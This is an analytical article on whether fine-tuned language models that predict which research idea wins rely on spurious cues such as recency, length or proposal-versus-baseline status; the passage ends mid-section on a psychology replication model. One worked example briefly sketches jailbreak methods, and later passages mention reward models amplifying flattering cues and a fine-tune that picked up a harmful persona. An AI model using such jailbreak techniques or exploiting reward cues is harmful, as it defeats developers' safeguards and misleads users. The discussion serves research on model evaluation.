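# Spurious feature reliance in fine-tuned predictors of experimental outcomes, and how to test for it

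## Predicting from its description which research idea will work

An outcome predictor is a model that reads descriptions of research ideas and predicts their experimental results before anyone runs the experiments. In machine learning research, the predictor is usually a large language model, and it usually predicts which of two methods for the same goal will score better. Researchers are interested in such predictors because language models can easily write hundreds of research proposals, but somebody still has to build and test each one. A predictor that picked the better idea even moderately often would help researchers decide which ideas to test first.

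The predictor might pick winners for the wrong reason, though. Suppose that in the papers behind the training data, the winning method usually has the longer description. The predictor could then score well by favouring long descriptions, regardless of what the methods do. Length would be a spurious feature, a property of the text that correlates with the outcome in the collected data but does not cause it. The predictor would then fail on bad ideas with long descriptions. High accuracy does not rule this out, because test data from the same source contain the same pattern.

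Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a commercial model from OpenAI, to predict which research idea would win a comparison, and it reached 77% accuracy. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, fine-tuned a much smaller model, with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and it reached 77.1%. The figures are close by coincidence, since they come from different comparisons, collected in different ways.

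### An idea pair and its label

One example from Wen and colleagues compares two methods of jailbreaking, which means writing prompts that get a chatbot to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. One method might wrap a forbidden request in a fictional story, and the other might search automatically for strings of characters that make the chatbot comply. Researchers test both on three benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test cases with an agreed way of scoring. The score here is the attack success rate, the share of requests that get a forbidden answer. If the story method scores higher on at least two of the benchmarks, it is labeled the winner, whether it wins narrowly on two or by a wide margin on all three.

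Each example, called an idea pair, consists of the two descriptions, the research goal (the benchmarks and their metrics) and the label. The predictor receives everything except the label, which it has to predict.

Untrained for this task, a language model can only draw on whatever it picked up from its general training. Fine-tuning adds a second round of training on examples of the one task. For each training pair the model assigns a probability to each of the two possible answers, and the procedure adjusts the model's parameters so that the correct answer becomes more probable. Mule and colleagues write the quantity to be minimised, the loss, as

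$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y \mid g, h_A, h_B)$$

where $g$ is the research goal, $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the two descriptions and $y$ is the correct label. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69; at 0.9 the loss falls to 0.11. The formula has no term for why an idea won. Anything in the descriptions that helps to raise $P$ lowers the loss, so a sound grasp of the method and a habit of preferring long texts count equally if they raise it equally.

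### Pairs from conference papers

No list of research ideas and their outcomes existed, so Wen and colleagues built one from published papers. They collected papers from ten conferences in language processing, general machine learning, computer vision and robotics, most of them from the preceding two years. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, for most of the reading. It discarded papers without experiments on methods, then extracted the research goal, the names of the competing ideas and their scores from the rest, mainly from the results tables.

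Next the pipeline summarised each idea in a standard format. A paper explains its own method at length but describes its baselines (the existing methods it compares against) in a few lines that may not be flattering. The pipeline therefore looked up each baseline's reference and summarised the baseline from its original paper, dropping the idea if it could not find one. The model was instructed to leave all empirical results out of the summaries, since a phrase like "improves accuracy by four points" would reveal the answer.

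Both ideas in a pair come from the results of the same paper. Scores from different papers may differ because the groups prepared their data differently or used models of different sizes, rather than because of the methods. Wen and colleagues label the idea that wins on more benchmarks as the better one. They removed ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks; the average pair has a little over three.

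They then divided the pairs by date. GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff is June 1, 2024, and every test pair contains at least one idea published after that, because the model could otherwise reproduce a result from its original training data instead of predicting it. The other idea in the pair can be a well-known older method. The division left 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing.

The most frequent error in the automatic extraction was reversing the direction of a metric. The pipeline sometimes treated higher perplexity as better, for instance, although perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Attack success rate is even harder to label, because whether a higher value is better depends on whether the paper is about attacks or defences. Sixteen students of computer science or electronic engineering checked the test pairs against the original papers, with a bonus for catching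 one another's errors. Over four rounds of cross-checking, each on a random sample of 400 examples, the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%. The training pairs were not checked this way, so GPT-4.1 was trained on noisier labels than it was tested on.

### Retrieval and fine-tuning

The finished system has two parts. The first is a retrieval agent, a program that searches the literature before the system makes a prediction. For each pair of ideas, the agent writes a search query, fetches the fifteen most relevant papers, has a language model summarise each in relation to the query, and discards any that turn out to be irrelevant. It repeats this cycle until it judges it has enough material. Since at least one of the ideas is new, the agent cannot look up the comparison itself, so it searches for work on the idea's components or for findings that might carry over. It searches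 only papers from before June 2024.

The predictor's accuracy depends on how the agent summarises papers. On 600 test pairs, Wen and colleagues found that untuned GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% without retrieval, 38.8% with summaries of abstracts and 53.0% with summaries of whole papers. They also found that using abstracts alone pushed the model towards the older idea in a pair, and that summaries of whole papers reduced this tendency. The literature given to a predictor can therefore shift its choices towards older or newer ideas, separately from the merits of the methods.

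The second part is a GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned to read the goal, the two ideas and the retrieved summaries and predict the winner. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored 51.4% on the test set with the best of ten prompts (51.9% in the paper's running text). OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 did about as well or slightly better. Fine-tuning on the plain labels raised GPT-4.1's score to 77.0%.

Adding written reasoning to the fine-tuning data did not help. Wen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write out chains of reasoning for the training pairs, kept those that ended in the right answer, and fine-tuned on reasoning and answer together. Accuracy was 48.0%, or 47.8% when a language model selected the chains. They suggest that a model which is right about half the time often reaches the right answer through unsound reasoning, so filtering by the answer leaves in many bad arguments. The improvement to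 77% came from training on labels alone, with no explanation of why one method beat another.

### The comparison with experts

To find out how hard the task is for people, Wen and colleagues chose 45 test pairs from five topics in language processing, such as reasoning, alignment and language-model agents. They recruited 25 researchers, five per topic. Each prediction included a written rationale and took about nine minutes. The researchers had written an average of 18.6 papers, and 68% had published on the topic they judged.

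The majority vote of the five experts was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best-performing expert in each topic raises the human score to 27 pairs (60.0%), but this overstates human accuracy because those experts were chosen based on their results on the same pairs.

The system beat the experts' majority vote by only seven pairs. A 95% interval runs from about 50% to 77% for the system's score and from about 35% to 63% for the experts'. The experts' failure is easier to believe than the exact size of the system's lead. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, but five people tossing coins would agree with theirs 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts toward the majority. The experts had little common signal on these pairs, and what they had did not help them pick the winner.

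That makes the system's result more impressive and more puzzling. If experienced researchers cannot tell from the descriptions which method works, a model that can either has learned something about methods that they have not or is using information they ignore.

### Pairs from leaderboards

Mule and colleagues instead took research outcomes from Papers With Code, a website that gathered leaderboards, which are public tables that rank methods by their scores on a benchmark. They copied the site's contents shortly before it closed, then traced each entry on 1,918 language-processing leaderboards to its paper. If that paper had only reused a method from elsewhere, they went back to the paper that introduced it. They then had a language model describe each idea, with instructions to omit results, comparisons and the names of methods. In a manual check of the test descriptions, about 4% were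 incomplete and about 8% were incorrect, and the team corrected or removed these.

Their labels are finer than a majority over several benchmarks. Each pair refers to a single benchmark, so the same two methods can appear twice with opposite winners. To measure how far apart two methods are, Mule and colleagues rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1, turned it round where lower is better, and averaged where a benchmark reports more than one. The gap between two ideas with scores $s_i$ and $s_j$ is then

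$$\Delta_{ij} = \frac{|s_i - s_j|}{\sigma}$$

with $\sigma$ the standard deviation of all scores on that leaderboard. They kept pairs whose gap lay within 0.2 of one, two or three standard deviations and labelled these tiers hard, medium and easy. Anything closer than 0.8 standard deviations dropped out. The test therefore contains no near-ties, which are common in practice and which no predictor could call reliably.

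The result is 11,488 pairs, with 10,619 for training and 869 for testing. No idea occurs on both sides of the split. In contrast to the June 2024 rule, however, the main test set covers roughly the same years as the training set, so it measures whether a predictor can judge unfamiliar ideas from a familiar period. (Mule and colleagues built a separate test from later papers in other fields.)

They fine-tuned two openly available models, Qwen3-8B from Alibaba and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's score from 20.1% to 77.1%. GPT-5, a much larger OpenAI model that they did not fine-tune, reached 61.1% at its highest reasoning setting. It scored 60.4% with three solved examples in the prompt, so a few examples evidently do not help as much as fine-tuning on thousands of labels.

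The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B got 70.9% of the hard pairs, 85.6% of the medium pairs and 84.6% of the easy pairs right. GPT-5 got 61.9%, 61.3% and 56.0%, though there are only 91 easy pairs. A predictor that tracks the quality of methods should do better when the gap between the two methods is wide, and the fine-tuned model mostly does. But a cue that shows up more strongly in lopsided pairs would produce the same pattern.

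### Swap-consistent accuracy

Untuned Qwen3-8B scores 20.1%, below the 50% expected from guessing on a single choice between two options, because of the scoring rule both teams use. Language models asked to compare two texts often favour one position, either first or second. To keep this from distorting the results, both teams present every pair twice, once in each order, and count it as correct only if the model names the right idea both times. The share of pairs that pass is the swap-consistent accuracy.

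Under this rule "chance" has no single value. A predictor that tosses a fresh coin for each presentation is right twice with probability ½ × ½, so it scores 25%. One that always names the first idea scores zero, because the swap turns every correct answer into a wrong one. And a predictor that picks an idea at random but sticks with it in both orders scores 50%. In general the score is a product:

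$$\text{swap-consistent accuracy} = c \times q$$

where $c$ is the share of pairs on which the two answers agree and $q$ is the share of those pairs on which they are correct. Mule and colleagues report enough to separate the two factors.

| Predictor, on the test set of Mule and colleagues | Same idea in both orders ($c$) | Correct among those ($q$) | Swap-consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
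| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 29.1% | 69.2% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 94.4% | 81.7% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untuned | 51.9% | 57.9% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 70.1% | 80.6% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5, highest reasoning setting | 89.0% | 68.7% | 61.1% |

Most of Qwen3-8B's improvement comes from greater consistency. If fine-tuning had raised only its consistency, leaving its accuracy on consistently judged pairs at 69.2%, it would have scored about 65%. That estimate is probably too high, since the few pairs the untuned model judged consistently may well have been the easier ones. The untuned model could tell something about the ideas, but its preference for one position hid this. Fine-tuning could correct this preference directly because Mule and colleagues included every training pair in both orders, with the label adjusted to match, so a model gains nothing from favouring the first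 idea or the second.

This also weakens their argument that the untuned models' low scores are a sign that these models had not simply memorized the leaderboard results during their original training. A score of 20% that comes mainly from position preference is weak evidence about what a model remembers. The fine-tuned model's 16-point advantage over GPT-5 has a different source. The two models are close in consistency, and most of the difference comes from how often their consistent answers are right.

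Wen and colleagues report one accuracy per model, without separating how often the model named the same idea in both orders from how often those consistent answers were correct. The same calculation therefore gives only a range for GPT-4.1. They describe its 51.4% as no better than random guessing, which is true if the model was consistent on every pair. If it was consistent on three quarters of the pairs, it was right on 69% of those, which is well above chance. The untuned models' scores of roughly 50% thus reflect both inconsistent and wrong answers, and fine-tuning may have reduced both in raising accuracy to 77%. The range is narrower for the fine-tuned model, which must have been consistent on at least 77% of the pairs and correct on at least 77% of those. The experts were scored more leniently because they judged each pair only once.

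### What the labels added

More recent models have some ability at related tasks without fine-tuning. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, collected 18,438 comparisons between solutions to machine learning problems. Language models that were also given a verified report on the data picked the better solution in 61.5% of them. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five current models to predict the new score after a proposed change to an existing program. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would get better or worse for 82% of the ideas, and Kimi K3, the weakest of the five, did so for 69%.

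These numbers do not apply to pairs of published methods. The models in the October 2026 experiment saw the current code, its score and the exact edit, and for half of the ideas Bansal and colleagues had asked for a change that would make the result worse. Someone reading the code can often spot such a change. But the results show that untuned models can have some knowledge of what works, so it is plausible that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 partly brought out knowledge that was already there. Wen and colleagues interpret their result this way, describing it as eliciting a capability.

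They argue that if the data held a trivial shortcut, a weaker model would have found it too, but fine-tuning the older GPT-3.5-turbo on the same 6,000 pairs raised it only from 45.0% to 53.7%. This is evidence against crude cues such as length, which a weak model should be able to pick up. It is weaker evidence against cues that require more knowledge, such as which of two methods is more recent. GPT-3.5-turbo's knowledge ends in September 2021, so it would often be unable to tell, whereas GPT-4.1 could frequently do so even with the dates removed. The same gap in knowledge would also make it harder for GPT-3.5-turbo to judge the methods on their merits, and the experiment cannot separate these two effects.

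The system also got 63.6% on a small set of unpublished ideas. Wen and colleagues tested it for reliance on superficial cues, and it passed most of the tests, but they write that "we cannot rule out the possible reliance on spurious features". Training on 6,000 labels with no reasons attached raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from about 51% to 77% on a task at which experts did no better than chance. It is unclear what the model learned from those labels.

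## How superficial cues enter the training data and get learned

Fine-tuning on winner labels can teach a model about research methods, about the texts that describe them, or both. Telling these apart requires a more precise definition of a spurious feature than one that correlates with winning but doesn't cause it, because some of the suspected cues do influence which method wins.

### Irrelevant cues and cues that depend on context

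Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, define spuriousness through interventions, which are imagined changes to one feature that leave the rest of the example alone. They use two probabilities from the theory of causation:

$$\text{PN} = P\left(Y_{X \neq x} \neq y \mid X = x,\; Y = y\right)$$

$$\text{PS} = P\left(Y_{X = x} = y \mid X \neq x,\; Y \neq y\right)$$

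Here $Y_{X=x}$ is the label the example would have if feature $X$ took the value $x$. If the label is "wins", the probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a winner would lose if the feature were removed, and the probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that a loser would win if it were added. Both average over everything else in the example. A feature's spuriousness is 1 − PS.

If a winning description mentions a famous lab, deleting the name would not change the experiment's result, and adding it to the losing description would not make that method win. The name's probability of necessity (PN) and probability of sufficiency (PS) are both zero, so the cue is irrelevant. Complexity can have a high PN, because removing a component from a winning method may well make it lose. But its PS is low, because adding a component to a losing method seldom makes it win. By this definition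 complexity is also spurious, since it does not determine the outcome by itself. But even an ideal judge has to consider it, together with the benchmark, the amount of data and the rest of the design.

Joshi and colleagues admit that their definition is strict. It makes almost every feature of a text spurious to some degree, because context can override almost any single feature. Grouping features by PN is useful because a predictor should ignore cues with low PN but use those with high PN in combination with other information.

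Correlation alone does not show whether a cue is spurious. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, demonstrates this with invented restaurant reviews whose writers tend to praise pizza and criticise sushi. The probability that a pizza review is positive is $(1+\alpha)/2$, where $\alpha$, between −1 and 1, measures the strength of the preference. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it is 75%, so the word "pizza" is informative about the verdict. The verdict is still invariant to the word, because replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" leaves the review positive. Among reviewers with the opposite taste, $\alpha$ would be negative and a predictor that relied on the word would do worse than chance.

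A word can also affect a review's meaning without being correlated with its label. If positive reviews are equally likely to contain "was delicious" or "wasn't disappointing", and negative ones "was disappointing" or "wasn't delicious", neither the verb nor the adjective alone predicts whether a review is positive, yet changing either one reverses the meaning. Eisenstein concludes that only knowledge of the subject can identify the correlations that threaten a predictor.

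Complexity in machine learning may resemble the second case. Zheng and colleagues had a language model score each solution from 1 to 10 for code engineering, model architecture and data handling. Picking the solution with the higher total was right in 50.8% of their comparisons. Complexity could still help on some problems and hurt on others, since the two effects would cancel out in the average.

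The same test sorts the other cues that researchers worry about:

| Cue | Would changing it alone change the result? | Why it might go with winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | No | Authors explain their own method at greater length |
| Fame of the lab | No | Well-known labs can afford larger models and more tuning |
| Recency | No | Later methods build on earlier ones and often start from stronger models |
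| Mathematical density | Only if the method changes too | A new method may come with a theoretical justification |
| Specialization | Often | A method designed for a task has an advantage on it |
| Complexity | Often | A new method often adds a component to an old one |

Mathematical density can refer to a method's description or to the method itself. A writer can add equations to a description or remove them without changing the method, but an optimisation procedure that uses more mathematics is a different method and may get a different score.

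Recency is the hardest cue to classify as superficial or not. The same method, run in the same way, would score the same if it came out two years later, so the date itself doesn't affect the score. But the date correlates with things that do, such as the quality of the pretrained models available at the time, and it is likely to remain informative for as long as the field keeps improving.

### The authors' method and its baselines

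Wen and colleagues only pair ideas from the same paper, so one idea is often the paper's own proposal and the other is a baseline. Some pairs may consist of two baselines, but they do not report how many. If the proposal usually wins, any text that reveals which idea is the proposal will help to predict the label.

Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026), in *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, measured how often new methods beat baselines in one long-established area, choosing the most useful columns of a dataset before training a model on it. In a sample of 28 studies published between 1994 and 2025, the new methods beat every baseline on an average of 78% of the reported datasets. Beating every baseline is harder than beating the single baseline in an idea pair. But Ebiele and colleagues also made winning easier, because they used the most favourable configuration when a study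 reported several and treated all the new methods in a study as a single entrant.

The average fell from 100% in studies from before 2010 to 68.5% in those from the 2020s. Over the same period, the average number of baselines rose from 2.6 to 7.7, and the average number of datasets from 3.4 to 11. New methods won less often as comparisons became broader, but with so few studies, other explanations are possible.

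A majority label like the one Wen and colleagues use can strengthen this pattern. Suppose that a new method beats its baseline on each of three benchmarks with probability 0.78, independently. It then wins at least two of the three with probability

$$0.78^3 + 3 \times 0.78^2 \times 0.22 \approx 0.88$$

Real results on related benchmarks are correlated, so the increase would be smaller. Still, if machine learning conferences resemble this area, a predictor that only recognised the proposal could be right on more than three quarters of the pairs that contain one. But GPT-3.5-turbo's small gain on the data of Wen and colleagues suggests that recognising the proposal from the summaries takes some knowledge of the field.

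Part of the proposal's advantage is real, because researchers try to improve on the methods they compare against, but part can come from how the comparison is set up. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed 82 articles that use machine learning to speed up the solution of equations from fluid mechanics. Of these, 76 reported that machine learning beat a standard numerical method, and 4 reported that it did worse. Sixty of the 76 used a weak baseline. Some compared the speed of a rough solution with that of a highly accurate one, and others used a numerical method far slower than the best available. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the baseline did better in seven.

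A label from such an article correctly records the outcome of the published experiment, but it is a poor guide to which method is better. Wen and colleagues had annotators check the test pairs and remove those in which one idea had an unfair setup, for example because it was included only as an upper or lower limit. The unchecked training pairs may still contain such cases.

Even a careful comparison can favour a newly proposed method. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) points out that inventors often know the test datasets, or earlier results on them, while designing the method. They may then unintentionally tailor the design to those datasets. The article recommends treating the first evaluation of any new method as provisional.

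These advantages help explain why several cues might predict the winner at once. The proposal tends to be the newer idea and tailored to the paper's problem, and it is often a more elaborate version of an existing one. Recency, specialization and complexity are then all partial signs that an idea is the paper's own proposal, and a predictor could learn any mixture of them.

### The comparisons that nobody publishes

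Proposed methods that lose to existing ones are also less likely to be published. The position paper *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) describes how researchers may quickly abandon a method that fails to beat the best existing one on a standard benchmark, because they do not expect to get it published.

Selective publication can greatly skew a training set. Suppose 100 teams each try a new method and 50 of the methods beat their baseline. If 45 of the successful teams publish and only 5 of the unsuccessful ones do, the new method wins in 90% of published comparisons. A predictor that always picks the new method would then score 90% on a test set drawn from the published papers, but 50% on the original 100 projects. Splitting the papers by date would not expose the problem, because the later papers were selected for publication in the same way.

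Data from psychology give a rough measure of how strong such a filter can be. Some psychology journals accept Registered Reports, which they commit to publishing before anyone knows the results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison in which 96% of 152 standard papers reported a positive result, against 44% of 71 Registered Reports. The filter may not explain the whole difference, because researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses.

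Collecting pairs in another way replaces one selection effect with another. Mule and colleagues pair leaderboard entries, which usually come from different papers, so neither method is simply the other's baseline. This weakens the advantage that a paper's own method has over its baselines. But the scores also reflect differences between the papers' experiments, which Wen and colleagues avoided. On a leaderboard covering several years, many of these differences favour the later entry, because its authors could start from a larger or better-trained model.

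Results from automated research avoid the publication filter. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 pairs of candidate solutions from the search records of AI agents working on 40 machine learning tasks. The agents explore a tree in which each solution can lead to improved versions. Each pair's label marks the solution with the higher best test score, counting the scores of its descendants. The search always extends the solution that currently scores highest, so a solution that starts well gets more descendants and more chances of a high score. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that this biases their labels. They used the pairs to compare predictors without fine-tuning the underlying models, but a model fine-tuned on such labels could learn to favour quick early gains.

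### What the summaries give away

The paper summaries that predictors read can carry cues of their own. Wen and colleagues summarised each baseline from its original paper, so length alone should not identify the proposal, but the summaries may still differ in how closely they fit the research goal. A baseline may have been designed years earlier for another problem, so its paper describes a general method or one aimed at different tasks. The summary of the new idea comes from the paper that ran the comparison, so it is more likely to match the benchmarks in the goal. A predictor could learn to favour the summary that fits the goal more closely. A closer fit is sometimes a sound reason to expect a method to win, but sometimes it only shows which summary came from the paper that ran the comparison.

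Mule and colleagues went further in making the descriptions alike. Their prompt specified a single flowing passage about each method, written as if someone were proposing it for the first time, with no benefits or limitations as well as no results. Their training set is almost balanced for length, either because of this prompt or perhaps by luck. The winner has the longer description in 51.8% of cases and the loser in 48.0%.

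The language model that writes the descriptions is still given the whole paper, including the results. One description that Mule and colleagues print, of a method for shrinking language models, ends by citing "a more efficient use of the training data", a kind of benefit that the prompt excludes. Most authors make such claims, so this phrase does not reveal the winner. But the descriptions would hint at the winner if the model wrote more confidently about methods with strong results.

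When Mule and colleagues checked the test descriptions by hand, they also looked for leftover results, but they describe no such check for the training set. If leaks remained only in the training pairs, the model might learn to rely on phrases that the test set lacks, which would tend to lower its measured accuracy. Leaks in both sets would raise it. The typical errors that Wen and colleagues list from their own check concern metrics, scores and unfair comparisons, not leftover results in the summaries.

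A similar worry applies to predictors that estimate a score instead of choosing a winner. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) presents a system that predicts benchmark scores from written descriptions, and acknowledges that the system's predictions may depend on reporting conventions and other regularities that do not cause the scores.

### Why training favours easy cues

Suppose that a cue points to the winner in three quarters of the pairs. If a model gives a probability of 0.75 to the idea that the cue favours, its average loss falls from 0.69, the value for pure guessing, to

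$$-0.75 \ln 0.75 - 0.25 \ln 0.25 \approx 0.56$$

without any understanding of either method.

Using the cue also weakens the training signal for learning anything else. The strength of a training pair's correction to the model's output is one minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer. At the start, this is 0.5 for every pair. Once the model relies on the cue, it drops to 0.25 for the three quarters of pairs that the cue gets right, halving their influence, and rises to 0.75 for the exceptions. The average falls from 0.5 to 0.375. The exceptions still push the model toward features that explain why the cue failed, so training does not stop at the cue.

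Models also learn easy cues more readily. A preference for newer methods is the same in every pair, so the corrections from thousands of pairs add up. The reasons one method beats another vary, so a lesson about retrieval in question answering may not help with a pair about machine translation, and the corrections partly cancel. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly describes shortcuts as decisions that a model reaches at earlier layers, after fewer steps of processing.

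*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a formal version of the argument. Its main example is a model that learns to write insecure code and also picks up a harmful persona. The analysis splits the fine-tuning loss into one part for the task and one for the accompanying trait. It assumes that the trait is simple to represent, that the task is complex, and that the original model did not associate the two. The less likely the trait is under the original model, the harder training pushes towards it. Recency does not quite fit this account, because a pretrained model may already associate newer methods with better results. Fine-tuning might then only strengthen that association.

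Researchers in language processing became widely aware of learned cues around 2018 through natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers had written many of the second sentences, and they often produced a contradiction by negating the first. A model could therefore use words like "not" to predict the label "contradiction" without using the first sentence. Models also learned to predict "implies" when the two sentences shared most of their words. Joshi and colleagues tested BERT-base, a language model from 2018, on sentence pairs for which this cue gives the wrong answer, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The actor was paid by the doctor". It got 12.9% of them right.

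BERT-base scored 82.5% on ordinary examples with the same high overlap and the same kind of answer. The specially built sentences used passives and other constructions that were rare in its training data, so part of the failure came from unfamiliar grammar. The way researchers construct a test can greatly affect how large a weakness appears.

Joshi and colleagues also balanced the training data so that a cue no longer predicted the label. They did this for an irrelevant cue (two exclamation marks at the end of a sentence) and for a cue with high PN (word overlap). After balancing, a model trained only on sentences with exclamation marks did about as well on sentences without them. A model trained only on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones. Overlap had not predicted the label in its training data, but the low-overlap pairs required different knowledge. By the same reasoning,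 a sound outcome predictor should be equally accurate whichever lab an idea comes from, but it may be less accurate when the simpler method wins, because those cases may be harder to judge.

Larger models have not outgrown the problem. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) finds that current language models rely on accidental links between sentence structure and subject area. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) follows a shortcut through fine-tuning, in a task that requires a model to extract patients' drug use from clinical notes. Without fine-tuning, Llama-70B wrongly inferred drug use in 66% of the notes that mentioned alcohol and 29% of those that did not. For smoking the figures were 61% and 30%. The smaller Llama-8B, fine-tuned on such notes, made far fewer errors: 32% against 12% for alcohol, and 36% against 7% for smoking. The gap for smoking thus hardly closed, from 31 points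 to 29, even though accuracy improved on both kinds of note. (The two models differ in size, so fine-tuning is not the only change.)

Reward models, the models most similar to outcome predictors, learn from pairs of chatbot answers labelled with the one that people preferred. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 examples from the training data of four reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, people had preferred it 54.4% of the time. The corresponding figure for list-style formatting was 65.5%.

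Bharadwaj and colleagues then had a language model rewrite answers to add one such feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They compared which version the reward models preferred with which version human judges preferred. Across five features, the average correlation between having more of the feature and being preferred was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people. On jargon, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time, although the skew in the training examples was only about four points above an even split.

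This suggests, but does not prove, that a model can turn a slight imbalance into a strong preference. The rewritten answers made each feature more noticeable than it is in ordinary data, which may have put people off, and Bharadwaj and colleagues say only that the models may amplify the skew. Models and people mostly agreed on list formatting. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers further evidence, including earlier work in which training greatly amplified a slight preference for length, and argues that reward models typically rely on several correlated cues at once. Near-balance in one cue, such as description length in Mule and colleagues' data, therefore gives only limited reassurance about the others.

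### How far the date alone would go

The newer idea wins in 57.1% of the training pairs and the older in 17.7%. In the remaining 25.2%, both ideas date from the same year. When the years differ, the newer idea wins 76% of the time.

The test set has a similar imbalance, so one can calculate the accuracy of a predictor that uses only publication years. It would pick the newer idea and guess when the years are the same. The calculation below assumes that it guesses the same idea in either order, and so gets half of the same-year pairs right.

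| Test pairs | Newer wins | Older wins | Same year | Date rule, different years | Date rule, all pairs | Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 240 | 106 | 148 | 69.4% | 63.6% | 70.9% |
| Medium | 169 | 67 | 48 | 71.6% | 68.0% | 85.6% |
| Easy | 73 | 12 | 6 | 85.9% | 83.5% | 84.6% |
| All | 482 | 185 | 202 | 72.3% | 67.1% | 77.1% |

The date rule would beat GPT-5, which reached 61.1%. If a separate coin toss decided each presentation of a same-year pair, the rule's swap-consistent accuracy would be 61.3%, almost the same as GPT-5's. A predictor can therefore score above 60% on this test set without judging the methods.

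The fine-tuned model does ten points better than the date rule, so the date cannot account for all of its accuracy. The model leads by almost 18 points on medium pairs but by only one on easy pairs. The date rule also becomes more accurate as the gap between the two methods widens, because pairs with large gaps more often consist of an old method and a new one. The fine-tuned model's higher accuracy on easy pairs than on hard ones is therefore weak evidence that it tracks quality.

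The descriptions contain no years or method names, so no predictor in this experiment could apply the rule directly. It would have to infer the dates from the content, which is often possible. For example, a description built around a recurrent network probably predates one that prunes a large pretrained language model and predicts its loss from scaling laws. Errors in the inferred dates would make the rule less accurate. If a predictor put 80% of the different-year pairs in the right order, the rule would pick the winner in 63% of all such pairs, down from 72% with perfect ordering. Mule and colleagues found that their fine-tuned model was more accurate when the newer idea had won, which would be expected if it made some use of apparent age.

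They argue that this is legitimate. Newer methods in language processing do tend to outperform older ones, so in their view a model that has learned this pattern has learned something true about scientific progress. The pattern is reasonable evidence when comparing methods from different years, but it is uninformative when the methods are the same age. A research group choosing between two proposals written in the same month can't use it, and might be misled if one proposal merely uses more fashionable components. Of the 869 test pairs, the 202 from the same year come closest to that situation.

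## An earlier case: predicting from wording whether psychology findings replicate

Psychology had a similar dispute in 2023, over a model that predicted from a paper's text whether its finding would replicate. A finding replicates if other researchers repeat the study on new participants and get the same result. Many findings don't replicate, and a single replication in psychology takes an average of 300 days, according to *Machine learning model has the potential to scale up replication research*, a University of Notre Dame press release about the model. A model that picked out the doubtful findings would help researchers decide which studies to repeat first. Outsiders obtained the disputed model's training data, rebuilt the model and looked for cues that its predictions relied on.

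### Scoring 14,000 papers from their words

In *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023; usually cited under Youyou, as the first author is Wu Youyou) trained a model on the main texts of 388 studies that researchers had already tried to replicate. They then used it to score the replicability of 14,126 papers, nearly everything that six leading psychology journals had published over 20 years.

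The model was much simpler than a large language model. It relied on two ways of turning a text into numbers. The first, TF-IDF, counts words and gives more weight to the rare ones. In its textbook form, the weight of word $t$ in text $d$ is

$$w_{t,d} = f_{t,d} \times \ln\frac{N}{n_t}$$

where $f_{t,d}$ is how often the word occurs in the text, $N$ is the number of texts and $n_t$ is the number of texts that contain the word. With 388 texts, a word that occurs in all of them gets a weight of zero, while one that occurs in only ten gets 3.66 per occurrence. The second technique, word2vec, gives every word a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words with similar contexts have similar vectors. Averaging the vectors of all the words in a text gives a vector for the text.

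Word counts and averaged word vectors both ignore word order, so "mood affects memory" and "memory affects mood" look identical. A model built on them can use only which words appear and how often, so it cannot follow a paper's argument.

Wu and colleagues used these numbers as inputs to two standard classifiers. Logistic regression multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the numbers and is trained on a different random sample of the data.

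The model's accuracy was 68%. Its AUC (area under the curve) was 0.74, which means it would score a randomly chosen study that replicated above a randomly chosen one that didn't 74% of the time. The AUC is more useful because accuracy depends on how many of the studies failed. *Critically Engaged Pragmatism* (Lee, 2026) describes the same team's earlier model, from 2020, which learned from 96 studies in a large replication project. The replication teams judged that 39% of the findings in that project had held up, so a model that always predicted failure would be correct about 61% of the time.

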